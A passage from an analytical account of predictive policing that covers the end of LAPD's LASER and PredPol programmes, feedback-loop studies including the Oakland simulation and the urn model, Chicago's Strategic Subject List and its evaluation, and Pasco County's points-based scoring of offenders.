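Measuring police time was as much a problem in the zones as in PredPol's boxes. Analysts drew the zones around clusters of gun crime and kept them for at least nine months. The department recorded 138,498 hours of police presence in them in 2018, but 51 per cent of that time came from empty parked cars. The department defended counting these cars because a parked police car can deter crime, which is reasonable on a shopping street. But three of the zones contained police facilities, and cars parked there may have supplied up to a third of the total. Violent crime fell by 5 per cent in the zones and by 4 per cent elsewhere in the same divisions. In the last quarter of 2018, recorded presence was 17 per cent lower than a year before and violent crime in the zones was 9 per cent lower, the opposite of what we would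 expect if more police presence simply meant less crime.

The main evidence for LASER came from Justice & Security Strategies, the research firm that helped design it. The firm credited the programme with a 56 per cent fall in murders in Newton, from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. Murders in a single division can vary widely from year to year, and the Inspector General knew of no later study in Newton or elsewhere.

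### How the programmes ended

The department stopped adding names to the Chronic Offender database in August 2018, before the review was finished. After the review came out, Chief Michel Moore dropped the list of individuals in a five-page memo to the commission, Police Magazine (2019) reported. He had also promised to rework the place-based strategies, according to Courthouse News Service, but a day after appearing before the commission, he and other leaders decided to end LASER. His spokesman told reporters that the department wanted to reassess the data because "it was inconsistent". Government Technology noted complaints that the department's data programmes unfairly targeted Black and Latino areas. The department's stated reason was poor record-keeping, so the decision did not settle whether the police should be scoring people at all.

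PredPol lasted longer than that, until April 2020, according to dates that reporters later compiled. In October 2019 the department had announced changes to it, and Government Technology reported Moore's view that the city needed location-based strategies and that the software did not unfairly target minority neighbourhoods. The department had told the Inspector General that it intended to move to "precision policing", which would combine crime analysis with more work alongside residents. That plan still relied on data to decide where police should concentrate, so ending the two named programmes was only a partial break with prediction.

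### The forecasts on an open server

The Inspector General's review covered only Los Angeles, but reporters were able to study the software's forecasts for other places too. For The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), The Markup and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million forecasts for 38 American police forces. PredPol had left the forecasts on an unsecured server, which the reporters found through a page on the Los Angeles police website.

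The Markup found that in at least 32 of the 38 places, the neighbourhoods with the most forecasts had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. Many white neighbourhoods had no forecasts for years. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that the software had no information about race and that areas got more boxes because their residents reported more crime. The Markup's comparison of forecasts with census figures cannot show whether he was right. The founders' own study of the Los Angeles trial found no significant difference in the minority share of arrests between days when patrols used the algorithm's forecasts and days when they used the analysts'. But that comparison would miss any bias that the algorithm and the analysts had both inherited.

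The server held nearly 9,600 forecasts of drug offences for Piscataway, New Jersey, although PredPol had said that it relied on reported crime. MacDonald said that the company advised against using drug offences but that police forces made their own decisions. The main safeguard against a feedback loop was therefore advice that customers could ignore. The company also knew from its founders' research that it could adjust the algorithm so that patrols fell less unevenly on Black and Latino residents, though the forecasts would be somewhat less accurate. It declined to do so, saying that the change would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. That choice may be defensible, but the company made it without sending the study to the police forces that used the software.

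The reporters could not determine how officers had responded to the forecasts, because nearly every force refused to release its records of how long officers spent in the boxes. Plainfield, New Jersey, released its records, which showed that officers visited less than 2 per cent of the boxes. Plainfield was therefore a good place to check the forecasts, because patrols could have changed few of the outcomes. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared about 23,600 forecasts with the city's crime reports and found that fewer than 1 per cent were right.

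A forecast also counts as a miss if a patrol deterred the crime, so The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) excludes the boxes police had visited. Plainfield's records may have missed some visits, and a patrol on the next street could also have deterred a thief. But it is hard to believe that unrecorded deterrence explains why more than 99 per cent of the forecasts missed.

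The low success rate does not by itself show that the software worked badly. Crime is rare in any one block on any one shift, so even a good ranking will be wrong nearly every time if each box counts as a prediction that a crime will happen. In Southwest, only about one in a hundred of PredPol's boxes contained a crime, yet the software did twice as well as an analyst. Judging it in Plainfield would require knowing how many crimes an ordinary map would have captured there with the same number of boxes. The low rate does, however, undermine the idea that an officer sent to a box should expect to find a crime there.

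Plainfield's forecasts were easy to check largely because officers had ignored them. A force that visited every box would have no unpatrolled boxes left for comparison. The Los Angeles trial avoided this problem by randomly withholding some of the algorithm's boxes from officers, and any force could have done the same for a few days a month.

PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021, and SoundThinking later took over its clients.

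## The Oakland simulation and the mathematics of feedback

Plainfield's officers ignored nearly all of their boxes, so their patrols could hardly change the records used for the next forecast. Kristian Lum and William Isaac, of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) in San Francisco, simulated the opposite case, in which police go wherever the forecasts direct them. In *To predict and serve?* (2016, reposted by the AI Incident Database), they ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug records from Oakland, California. Oakland had not deployed the software, and no officer acted on the forecasts. In *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, a summary for HRDAG, Lum describes what would have happened "if this algorithm actually had been used".

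### Drug records in Oakland

To measure bias in police records, Lum and Isaac needed a second source on where crime happens. Most offences have no such source at the neighbourhood level. Drug use is an exception, because a large federal health survey asks people about it without exposing them to arrest. Lum and Isaac combined the survey's 2011 results with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the make-up of the real city, to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of the map.

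The estimates placed drug users throughout the city, roughly in line with its population. But the police records for 2010 showed about 200 times as many drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard as in the areas outside. Most residents of those two areas were non-white and had low incomes.

Lum and Isaac then produced a forecast for every day of 2011 and counted how often the algorithm flagged each square. It mostly flagged squares where police had already recorded many drug crimes. Black residents would have faced targeted patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal across the groups.

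Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime, that it used crime reports instead of arrests, and that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac had chosen drugs because the survey gave them something to compare with the police records, and that their data included reports that led to no arrest. Reporters later found PredPol's drug forecasts for Piscataway, so the first objection was not wholly true. Lum also said that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and cited research that most drug use takes place indoors. A map of users' homes is still a poor guide to the other third or so of the incidents, which were mostly dealing. The survey was also national, so the estimates would miss a neighbourhood with unusually heavy drug use for its mix of residents. These weaknesses are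 real, but they would have to be enormous to explain a gap of 200 to 1.

Lum and Isaac's first run used only the real records. In a second run, they assumed that officers find more crime where they spend more time. Each day they added 20 per cent to the crimes recorded in the flagged squares and had the algorithm use the increased counts to forecast the following days. The gap between the predicted crime rate in flagged squares and the rate elsewhere kept growing compared with the first run. This result does not depend on the drug survey.

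The result depends on the assumption that patrols add 20 per cent to recorded drug crime in the squares the algorithm flags. The simulation also assumed that patrols deterred nobody. Because the increase was always calculated from the police's actual records for that day, a square flagged every day would finish the year with only 20 per cent more recorded drug crime than in those records. The simulation shows how a forecast can exaggerate an existing difference, and a mathematical model by another group shows how that difference could grow without limit.

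### One officer and two neighbourhoods

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) reduces the problem to an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a past crime record, with one colour for area A and another for area B. Every day the police draw a ball and send their one officer to the area its colour represents. If the officer finds a crime there, they put the ball back with another of the same colour. If not, they put back only the ball they drew.

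Let p be A's share of the balls, which is also the chance that the officer goes to A. An officer in A finds a crime with probability a, and an officer in B with probability b. On any day, then, the chance of a new record for A is pa, and the chance of a new record for B is (1 − p)b. If the urn holds n balls, a new one for A raises A's share by (1 − p)/(n + 1), and a new one for B lowers it by p/(n + 1). The expected change in p is therefore

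[pa(1 − p) − (1 − p)bp] / (n + 1) = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (n + 1)

As long as both areas have some records, p(1 − p) is positive, so whether p rises or falls depends only on which area has the higher rate. If a stays larger, p keeps rising towards 1, and if b stays larger, p keeps falling towards 0, without settling at a value in between.

Suppose that a is 0.6 and b is 0.4 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the police divide each year's visits in proportion to the previous year's finds. They begin by dividing their visits equally. For every 100 visits they find 30 crimes in A and 20 in B, so A has 60 per cent of the new records and gets 60 per cent of the next year's visits. That would be a reasonable place to stop, since A has 60 per cent of the crime. But 60 visits to A now produce 36 finds and 40 visits to B produce 16, which raises A's share of the new records to 69 per cent. Its share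 reaches 77 per cent the year after that and 98 per cent after ten years. B then gets about 2 per cent of the visits, although it still has two crimes for every three in A.

The ratio of A's records to B's is multiplied by a/b each year, here 1.5, so it grows more slowly when the two rates are closer. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, A takes less than six years to collect ten records for every one of B's, compared with nearly 58 years at 0.51 and 0.49.

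The original urn changes more slowly than this yearly version because it never discards a ball, so each new ball changes the mix less as the urn fills. Starting from ten balls of each colour and following the average path, A would reach 75 per cent after about 630 visits and 91 per cent after about 19,000, which is more than 50 years at one visit a day. PredPol dropped records after 365 days, so it would have behaved more like the yearly version if it had relied on discovered crime.

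If the two areas have equal crime, the expected change is zero whatever the value of p. An urn that starts with 80 balls for A and 20 for B will, on average, keep sending the officer to A four times in five. This may describe Oakland better, if drug use there was as even as Lum and Isaac estimated. The old pattern of policing can do harm without getting worse, and new records would never correct it.

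### Correcting the count

Ensign and colleagues also worked out how to stop the runaway by changing the records that go into the software, without touching the software itself. The trouble is that A's crimes have more chances to enter the records, because the officer is there more often. So the police count a find in A only with probability 1 − p, and a find in B only with probability p. A new record for A now has probability pa(1 − p), and one for B has probability (1 − p)bp. The factor p(1 − p) appears in both, so new records arrive in the ratio a to b however the officer divides the day. The expected change in p becomes

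p(1 − p)[a(1 − p) − bp] / (n + 1)

This is zero when p equals a/(a + b), which is 0.6 in the example. Below 0.6 the share tends to rise, and above 0.6 it tends to fall.

If A has reached 90 per cent of the visits, for instance, 100 visits produce 54 finds in A and 4 in B. The police count a tenth of A's finds, or 5.4, and nine tenths of B's, or 3.6. That is a ratio of 60 to 40, so A's share starts to fall. But the police leave about 49 of the 58 crimes they found out of the forecast, so the correction works slowly when the records are most lopsided.

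The correction also requires every area to have some chance of a visit. Drawing a ball gives B that chance as long as one of its balls remains. PredPol listed the top 20 boxes, so the box ranked 21st had no chance of a directed patrol that day. Reweighting cannot recover discoveries that were never made because no officer was there. To use the correction, a force would have to send some patrols at random.

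Even then, p would settle according to what officers find per visit, which depends on what they look for. Isaac's doctoral dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (2018), describes a change of strategy in New York that moved enforcement against public marijuana possession from transit and tourist areas to housing projects in Brooklyn and Queens. Arrests for the offence rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, and those made by the housing police rose from none to 3,769. If officers search more people in A than in B, a is higher than b, and the corrected urn will send them back to A.

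### Leaving out discovered crime

A simpler safeguard is to forecast only from crimes the public reports, leaving out those the police discover. PredPol offered this as its defence, and the urn model partly supports it. Suppose that people in A report 0.3 crimes a day and people in B report 0.2, whether or not the police visit, and that the urn also counts the crimes the officer still finds at the old rates. Once A's share passes 60 per cent, the reports lower it and the discoveries raise it, and the two effects balance at about 69 per cent. Ensign and colleagues proved more generally that reports weaken the runaway feedback but do not entirely remove the distortion.

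For ordinary crime, reports probably outnumber discoveries by much more than that. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report about 80 per cent of the crimes that police learn of, and officers on the scene discover about 6 per cent. In those proportions A's share would settle at 61 per cent, so the feedback would hardly matter. Few drug offences are reported, so reports do little to correct the share. A force that leaves out discoveries therefore gives up almost all forecasting of drug crime, and this evidence supports doing so.

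Differences in reporting can skew patrols even without a feedback loop. Suppose patrols are allocated in proportion to reported crime, and A and B have equal numbers of burglaries. If people in A report eight in ten and people in B report four in ten, A will get two thirds of the patrols from the first day. A study of Bogotá by Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Bogotá researchers generated artificial crimes to match each district's rate of victimisation, then deleted some according to how often victims there go to the police. Districts with low reporting got fewer predicted hot spots than their crime warranted. This happened with both a model of PredPol's type and a plain moving average, so switching between them would not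 have helped. The researchers did not simulate any patrols, so feedback did not cause the shortfall.

The neighbourhoods that lose out this way may distrust the police but still want fewer burglaries. A false negative caused by unreported crime leaves victims with too little police attention, though debate about predictive policing tends to focus on too much. Isaac cites a study of American victims between 1973 and 2005 in which only 40 per cent of non-lethal violent incidents and 32 per cent of property crimes were reported to the police, and non-white victims were less likely to report. Police also decide which complaints to record. The 2024 paper on under-reporting describes research in Kensington, where officers tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from the white working class, while people in racially mixed areas were less willing to complain.

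Reports are not entirely independent of patrols either. Isaac cites an estimate by the economist Steven Levitt that a 10 per cent increase in officers per head is associated with a 1.5 per cent increase in the rate at which people report household thefts. That would create a weak feedback loop even in a system that used no data on discovered crime.

Scaling up the figures from places that report too little crime requires knowing how much is missing. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a more modest method, which compares each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas and flags unusual ones for an auditor. The paper acknowledges that the comparison cannot show whether an area is unusual because its residents have stopped calling the police or because it has less crime.

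### Ratchets and unlawful records

The urn concerns places, but Bernard Harcourt described a similar process for groups of people, which he called a ratchet. In the invented figures from his argument about total crime, 1,000 people offend at a rate of 10 per cent and 9,000 others at 5 per cent, so the smaller group contains 100 of the 550 offenders, or 18 per cent. If police make 1,000 checks and spend half of them on the smaller group because it is riskier, they catch 50 people from that group and 25 from the larger one. The smaller group then accounts for 67 per cent of the arrests. If police divide the next 1,000 checks in proportion to those arrests, it will account for 80 per cent of the new arrests.

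The records overstate the difference between the groups, even though the forecast was right that the smaller group offended more and the arrests may all have been justified. In job applications and parole hearings, others may treat these records as a measure of how criminal the group is. Shreveport's model, for example, counted a block as riskier if someone on parole lived there. Harcourt's mechanism can work without software, but software can repeat the steps every morning.

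All of this assumes that each record describes a real crime. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford considered what happens when police have planted evidence, made false arrests or manipulated their statistics. They examined 13 American jurisdictions that used or developed predictive tools while under official investigation or court-monitored agreements over unlawful policing. The overlap shows that tainted records were available, though it is much harder to establish which of them entered a particular model. In the urn, false arrests in A add balls of A's colour. The correction would not remove them, because it adjusts for how often officers visit but treats their records as accurate. Someone who knows how the records were made has to remove them, and police forces seldom record which of their arrests were unlawful.

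### Arrests in the field

The Los Angeles trial, which compared the algorithm's boxes with an analyst's, made it possible to check some of this against real arrests. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between the algorithm's days and the analyst's days, either across the divisions or within the boxes. Total arrests in each division were also the same, except in Southwest, where they were slightly lower on the algorithm's days, a difference just short of statistical significance.

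Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the locations. The feedback theory would predict this, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime, so the researchers compared arrests per crime. In North Hollywood, the ratio was 7.0 per cent in the analyst's boxes and 5.6 per cent in the algorithm's. In Southwest, it was 10.3 and 10.7 per cent, and in Foothill, 14.9 and 8.5 per cent. Only the Foothill difference was significant. If officers had been making many extra arrests in the algorithm's boxes for things nobody had reported, the ratio should have been higher there.

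This is decent evidence that a PredPol map did not make officers more inclined to arrest people than an analyst's map did. It is much weaker evidence about feedback loops. Any bias that built up over the months would have affected days with either map, and arrests had little effect on the next forecast because the software used reported crime. Brantingham and colleagues made this last point too, and wrote that pessimism might be warranted if a force used arrests or discretionary offences instead. They had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and they did not test whether arrests in Los Angeles were biased to begin with. Brantingham and Mohler had also founded PredPol.

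Ranae Jabri, an economist then at Duke University with no such stake, compared the boxes with similar places that police were not told to visit. The working paper *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) covers an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people, where police received 24 PredPol boxes per district each shift. On 20 November 2019, the department added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes that determined the daytime boxes, which changed the map. PredPol also went on calculating boxes the old way, without sending them to anyone. Jabri could therefore compare crime in these boxes before and after officers stopped receiving them, allowing for those that also appeared on the new map.

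Serious property and violent crime was about 30 per cent lower when officers got the boxes. It also fell in the surrounding squares, so the patrols did not seem to move it nearby. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that runs from almost no reduction to about 62 per cent. The department also kept no record of where its cars went, so Jabri could measure only the effect of sending the map.

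Traffic incidents, which police mostly discover themselves, appeared to increase, as did arrests of Black people in those incidents, though both increases were only marginally significant. For serious violent crime, the inequality arose instead because arrests of white people fell in and around the boxes, while arrests of Black people did not fall significantly. Relative to Jabri's estimate of what would have happened without the patrols, the difference between the two groups was significant in the wider area and marginally significant in the boxes alone. Her figures imply that the patrols eliminated about four fifths of white arrests for violent crime inside the boxes. That effect is too large to take at face value, though its direction is more believable.

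The two studies do not contradict each other. Brantingham and colleagues compared one map with another, while Jabri compared boxes on the map with boxes that had dropped off it. Both maps in Los Angeles could have made arrests more unequal than they would have been with no map.

### When loops amplify, fade or cancel

Jabri's results also show that a single forecast can set off feedback loops in opposite directions. Calls about gunshots, one of the inputs, more than doubled in the boxes, perhaps because officers heard shots or because residents called when a patrol car was near. Burglaries, robberies, assaults and car thefts fell. The rise in gunshot calls would have tended to keep a box on the map, and the fall in the other crimes would have tended to remove it. The fall was about five times as large as the rise in absolute numbers, so the boxes' totals went down and the overall effect was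 probably to move patrols elsewhere. She concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on the types of crime in the model.

Researchers outside policing distinguish self-fulfilling predictions from self-negating ones (Fybish and Susnjak, *When Predictions Shape Reality*, 2025). If doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, the prediction helps bring about the death. If a hospital arranges extra care because a model predicts that a patient will be readmitted, the extra care may prevent the readmission. Similarly, a prediction that sends police to a marked square is self-fulfilling when they make a drug arrest there and self-negating when their presence deters a burglary.

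Whether the forecasts in such a loop stabilise depends on the strength of the feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses models that engineers repeatedly retrain on data the models have influenced. In his simplest case, the next forecast equals s + βf, where f is the current forecast, s is the part of the outcome that would occur whatever anyone predicted, and β is the strength of the feedback. For a square on a police map, s could be the ten crimes a month that residents report regardless of patrols. A positive β means that each predicted crime leads officers to record more crime, and a negative β means that patrols deter crime. The results below use invented values of β and a first forecast of ten.

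| β | Successive forecasts | Final level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10, 12, 12.4, 12.48 | 12.5 |
| −0.3 | 10, 7, 7.9, 7.63 | 7.7 |
| 1.1 | 10, 21, 33.1, 46.4 | none |

When β lies between −1 and 1, the forecast settles at s/(1 − β). If β is negative, the forecast swings above and below that value before settling, because a successful patrol makes the square look safe, the next forecast is lower, police send fewer officers, and some of the crime returns. If β is above 1, the forecasts grow without limit unless the engineers add a penalty that shrinks each one. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty stabilizes the forecasts even when feedback is strong. He also proves that if β is the same everywhere, the forecasts for different places end up in the right proportions, which is enough to rank squares for patrol.

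Policing is unlikely to meet the condition that β is the same everywhere. Suppose two squares each have ten reported crimes a month. In one, officers stop and search freely, so β is 0.5, and in the other they only drive through, so β is zero. The forecasts settle at 20 and 10 crimes a month, so the first square looks twice as dangerous as the second, even though both have the same number of reported crimes. A police force that checked only whether its forecasts had stabilised would miss this.

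Hardt's formula also helps explain why Ensign's urn performs so badly. When the data include only crime that police discover, there is no s, because an area that police don't visit produces no records, and whichever area has the stronger feedback takes over. Reports from the public supply s, but this stable signal would then be the pattern of reporting. If reporting is skewed as the Bogotá study assumed, the loop will settle on a skewed map.

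An ordinary map of past crimes can also produce feedback loops. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared PredPol's algorithm with traditional hot-spot mapping. Both developed bias through feedback. PredPol's forecasts were more accurate and its bias was smaller on average over the 300 days, but that bias grew faster, so it might have become the larger of the two in a longer simulation. When the researchers used all crime records from 2018 and 2019, both methods sent a larger average share of officers to white neighbourhoods, the reverse of the Oakland result. A simulation of one city is therefore not a safe basis for assuming the size or direction of a loop in another.

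Under Hardt's assumptions, a police force could in principle calculate β, the strength of its own feedback, from three successive forecasts. In the first row of the table, the forecasts rise by 2 and then by 0.4, so β is 0.4 divided by 2, or 0.2. In practice, crime also changes with the weather and the school holidays, and the calculation cannot separate those changes from the feedback. The force could separate them by randomly withholding some boxes from patrol, since the season affects patrolled and unpatrolled boxes alike. It would then have to compare everything its officers recorded in the two sets of boxes, including stops and searches that led to no arrest.

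## Chicago and Pasco County, where lists of people guided enforcement

In March 2013 the Chicago police gave district commanders a list of 426 residents, drawn largely from those whom a statistical model rated at high risk of being murdered. A police force can leave a few patrol boxes unvisited at random and learn from the comparison, but the Chicago police refused to let researchers leave anyone off the list at random. The Strategic Subject List, as it was called, went through several versions before the department closed the programme in 2019. Over much the same years, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, scored residents with a cruder formula and sent deputies to their homes. Most of the people listed in the two places got more attention from the police, although both forces said that their programmes would steer people towards help.

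### How Chicago scored people

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the models from police records, and federal grants to the department covered $3.8 million of the cost. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), who had also evaluated the Shreveport trial, evaluated the first version for RAND in *Predictions put into practice*. That version had only two inputs. The first was the number of people arrested with the subject who were later murdered. The second was the number of murder victims who had been arrested with someone who had been arrested with the subject. The model used links from the past five years and gave recent ones more weight, and each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before.

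The score gave a person's estimated risk of being murdered as a multiple of the general public's, so a score of 100 meant 100 times the usual risk. For people with many links, the curve produced multiples in the thousands. Saunders and colleagues thought these reflected the shape of the curve more than any real difference in danger, and the model recorded all the highest scores as "500+".

The 426 people on the first list were about 233 times as likely to be murdered over the following year as Chicagoans without a criminal record, but that baseline risk was so low that only three of them were murdered. The city had 405 murder victims that year, so even perfect protection for everyone on the list would have prevented less than 1 per cent of the killings.

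Later versions predicted whether someone would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, within the next 18 months. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists their inputs. Version 5 counted the times a person had been shot or seriously assaulted and their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs. It also used gang affiliation, whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling, and age at the latest arrest, with younger people scoring higher. Version 6 dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation and sorted people into tiers instead of giving them a number.

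The score was hard to act on because it covered both likely shooters and likely victims. A commander might want to watch a likely shooter and warn a likely victim, but could not tell from the score which one a person was. Commanders had already had this problem with the first version, whose list mixed violent people with others who were in danger because of addiction, gambling or the company they kept.

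By July 2018, the model had scored 399,412 people. That figure isn't comparable with the 426 on the first list, which included only people commanders were supposed to act on. But by then any officer could look up any score on the department's dashboard, so a low rank no longer hid a person from officers' view. The model scored everyone police had arrested in the previous four years, including people whose only arrest was for a non-violent misdemeanour. It did not score gunshot victims who had never been arrested, because the department gave permanent identity numbers only to people it had arrested and fingerprinted. In the year RAND studied, about a fifth of Chicago's murder victims had no criminal record, and police could not have used a model built this way to warn any of them.

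### What commanders did with the list

The Custom Notification Program was meant to use the scores to find people at risk and put them in touch with social services. The department also allowed commanders to use a high score as one of ten criteria for a joint program with prosecutors, which aimed to "detain, convict, and incarcerate" repeat offenders. The list was also part of the city's gang strategy, and from March 2015 officers mentioned scores in their arrest reports. Several senior officers told the Chicago Office of Inspector General that the models were only for the notifications, but the department's written orders contradicted this.

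Even a notification could harm the person who received it, because under the order governing the programme, prosecutors could treat that person more harshly after a later arrest. The model counted arrests even without a conviction, so a man could score highly because of dropped charges, receive a notification because of his score, and then face a heavier charge because of the notification the next time he was arrested.

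During the 2013 pilot, few people on the list received anything so organized. Headquarters told commanders they would have to answer for how they dealt with these "persons of interest", but gave them almost no guidance on what to do. RAND's researchers interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and observed 48 presentations at the department's CompStat meetings. Nobody mentioned the list in 33 of the presentations. In nine, senior officers discussed it and advised commanders, for example, to stop making arrests for minor offences, after which people went straight home, and to look for ways to detain them for longer. The researchers saw no sign that anyone later checked whether commanders had taken the advice.

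So commanders improvised, as they had in Shreveport. In seven districts officers went looking for the people on the list, usually at home. In ten they were told to make contact if they happened to notice someone on the list, especially if that person was behaving suspiciously. The other five districts did some of both. Only one district formally offered help. Its commander or her stand-in visited people on the list with a worker from a charity that coordinates services for former prisoners, and told them or their families about the risk of being killed. Less than 5 per cent of the people on the list lived in that district, and RAND could not find out whether any of them received a service.

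A visit could also put someone in danger. In 2013, police visited Robert McDaniel, a young man from the West Side with no record of violence. He later told the journalist Matt Stroud that neighbours who saw the police at his door took him for an informer, and that he was shot twice in the following years because of it. His account alone can't prove that the visit led to the shootings. But anyone checking the model by counting how many listed people were later shot would have counted him as a correct prediction.

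### RAND's evaluation

Because the department had not selected people at random, the researchers needed unlisted people who resembled the listed ones. They could find some because the department had made the list inconsistently. Every district was supposed to contribute its 20 highest scorers, much as every Los Angeles division had to find 12 names for LASER. Quieter districts therefore listed people with modest scores, while busy ones had more high scorers than headquarters chose to include. Headquarters staff also changed some selections after reviewing their own intelligence.

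Saunders and colleagues began with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a murder victim but were not on the list. They gave the most weight to those who most resembled the listed group in age, race, arrest history and score, which produced a comparison group with an effective sample size of about 273. The listed group still had somewhat higher scores and more second-degree links, and the analysis adjusted for both.

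Being on the list made no detectable difference to whether someone was murdered or shot over the following year. The city's murders fell by about four a month from the time the list came out, but the decline had begun before the list existed. When the researchers tested hypothetical earlier start dates for the programme, as far back as October 2012, they found drops of similar size or larger.

People on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the matched comparison group to be arrested for a shooting, the only one of five outcomes that differed significantly. The numbers are very small, with nine people arrested from the list and five from the comparison group. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy records the pilot as "no evidence of effect", which is fair for preventing violence but leaves out the list's possible effect on who was arrested.

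The arrests have at least three possible explanations. First, police attention might have provoked listed people into violence, as some earlier crime-prevention schemes had done. The researchers doubted this, because a burst of shootings by people on the list would surely have come up in meetings and interviews, and it had not. Second, officers might have stopped listed people more often and so caught more of them. Officers did have more contact with listed people, who were about 50 per cent more likely to have a contact card filled in about them, though some of that increase may have come from officers recording meetings they would otherwise have left unrecorded. But the extra contact accounted for hardly any of the difference in shooting arrests.

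The police offered the third explanation, that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. RAND found this plausible and suggested that the list might have "improved justice by identifying more perpetrators", but the study counted arrests and did not follow them to court. Another possibility is that headquarters, which used its own intelligence to decide who went on the list, picked people it already had reason to think were violent. The researchers could match people only on recorded data, and they acknowledged that unrecorded differences might remain.

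If the police were right about how officers used it, officers were looking for killers with a model designed to find people likely to be killed. That use would also have made the model harder to judge, because an arrest for a shooting would look like a successful forecast even if the detective had started with the list. From version 5 at the latest, arrests for violence were also an input to the score.

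### Version five and the end of the programme

When RAND published its evaluation, the department said it was already using version 5, the kind of reply Ferguson had feared. The model's developers reported a large improvement. They said 29 per cent of the top 400 people on a later version became involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is far better than three murders in a year among 426 people, but the two figures measure different things, and the 29 per cent may include people whom the police arrested because they were on the list. A better ranking would not have answered RAND's main criticism, that nobody had decided what officers should do with the names.

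The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5. It also found that the department had not updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man who had stayed out of trouble for those two years kept his old score, and someone first arrested in 2017 had no score. Some records were wrong, including entries for crimes committed after the supposed offender's death. The only training material for commanders described version 3.

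Officers relied on guesswork about who had a score. One district commander estimated that 95 per cent of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said that all of them were. The department's data showed 16 per cent. These officers were reading a belief they already held into the scores more than they were deferring to the model, so it is difficult to call this automation bias.

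The department also did not keep track of where the scores went. The county sheriff had an agreement to receive them, prosecutors sometimes got them with case records, and the mayor's office received briefings on shootings that noted whether the people involved had a score. Yet senior technical staff told the Inspector General that no outside agency had access to the scores. None of the outside agencies had guidance on what the scores meant.

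The police closed the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after the federal grant ran out. They had made no plan to fund it themselves and had not obtained the algorithm from the university. Karen Sheley of the ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, said that the department should never have used the models. The notifications continued without the models, as did the threat of harsher charges for people whom officers referred by other means.

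### Pasco County's points

Chris Nocco became sheriff of Pasco County, north of Tampa, in 2011. He told reporters that his office would work out where crime was likely and who was likely to commit it, and deputies would then find those people and "take them out". His office eventually had a 30-person section and a $2.8 million budget for this approach, known as intelligence-led policing, according to the Tampa Bay Times investigation *Targeted* (McGrory and Bedi, 2020).

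The Pasco Sheriff's Office's *Intelligence-Led Policing Manual* (2018) explains how the office identified what it called prolific offenders. Anyone with at least two arrests in three years for burglary, car theft, robbery or certain other offences entered the pool. Each arrest then earned points:

- 5 for homicide or a violent crime with a gun
- 4 for other serious violence, or for an aggravated burglary or car theft
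- 3 for an ordinary burglary or car theft
- 2 for offences such as grand theft and most drug crimes
- 1 for anything else

A person suspected of an offence in the first four groups got half the points for that offence. The formula added more points for missing a court date, for breaking the terms of probation, and for appearing in five or more crime reports, even as a witness or a victim. Gang members got an extra 10 per cent.

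A hypothetical teenager with three arrests for breaking into cars, whom detectives suspect of four more break-ins, would get 9 points for the arrests and 6 for the suspicions, for a total of 15. A man with two arrests for armed violence would get 10. The manual's justification for such results is that the score is meant to find people who keep reoffending, regardless of how serious their offenses are. The score also counts an arrest in full even if prosecutors dropped the charge.

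The manual gives deputies who visit people at home inconsistent accounts of what the score means. It says that past behaviour "may or may not predict future behavior", but the appendix that sets out the formula describes a prolific offender as someone who "is not likely to reform and has taken to a career of crime".

Every three months a computer produced the ranking, and analysts reviewed it by hand to choose 100 people. Analysts and commanders also picked a separate "Top 5", supposedly the key figures in criminal networks, and McGrory and Bedi found no criteria for that choice in the manual. The office ran another system that combined schoolchildren's grades, attendance, police records and child-welfare data to mark some as at risk of becoming offenders. Low marks and having been the victim of a crime both counted against a child. The manual recommends services and alternatives to arrest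 for these children, but it recommends asking prosecutors to bring charges in adult court for a child already on the offender list.

### At the door

Under the manual, deputies were to visit each prolific offender at least once a quarter and arrest them for any crime. In practice, visits could be far more frequent. Rio Wojtecki was 15 when he became a target in September 2019, nearly a year after his arrest for stealing motorized bicycles from carports. By the following January, deputies had been to his home at least 21 times, even though he already had a state probation officer.

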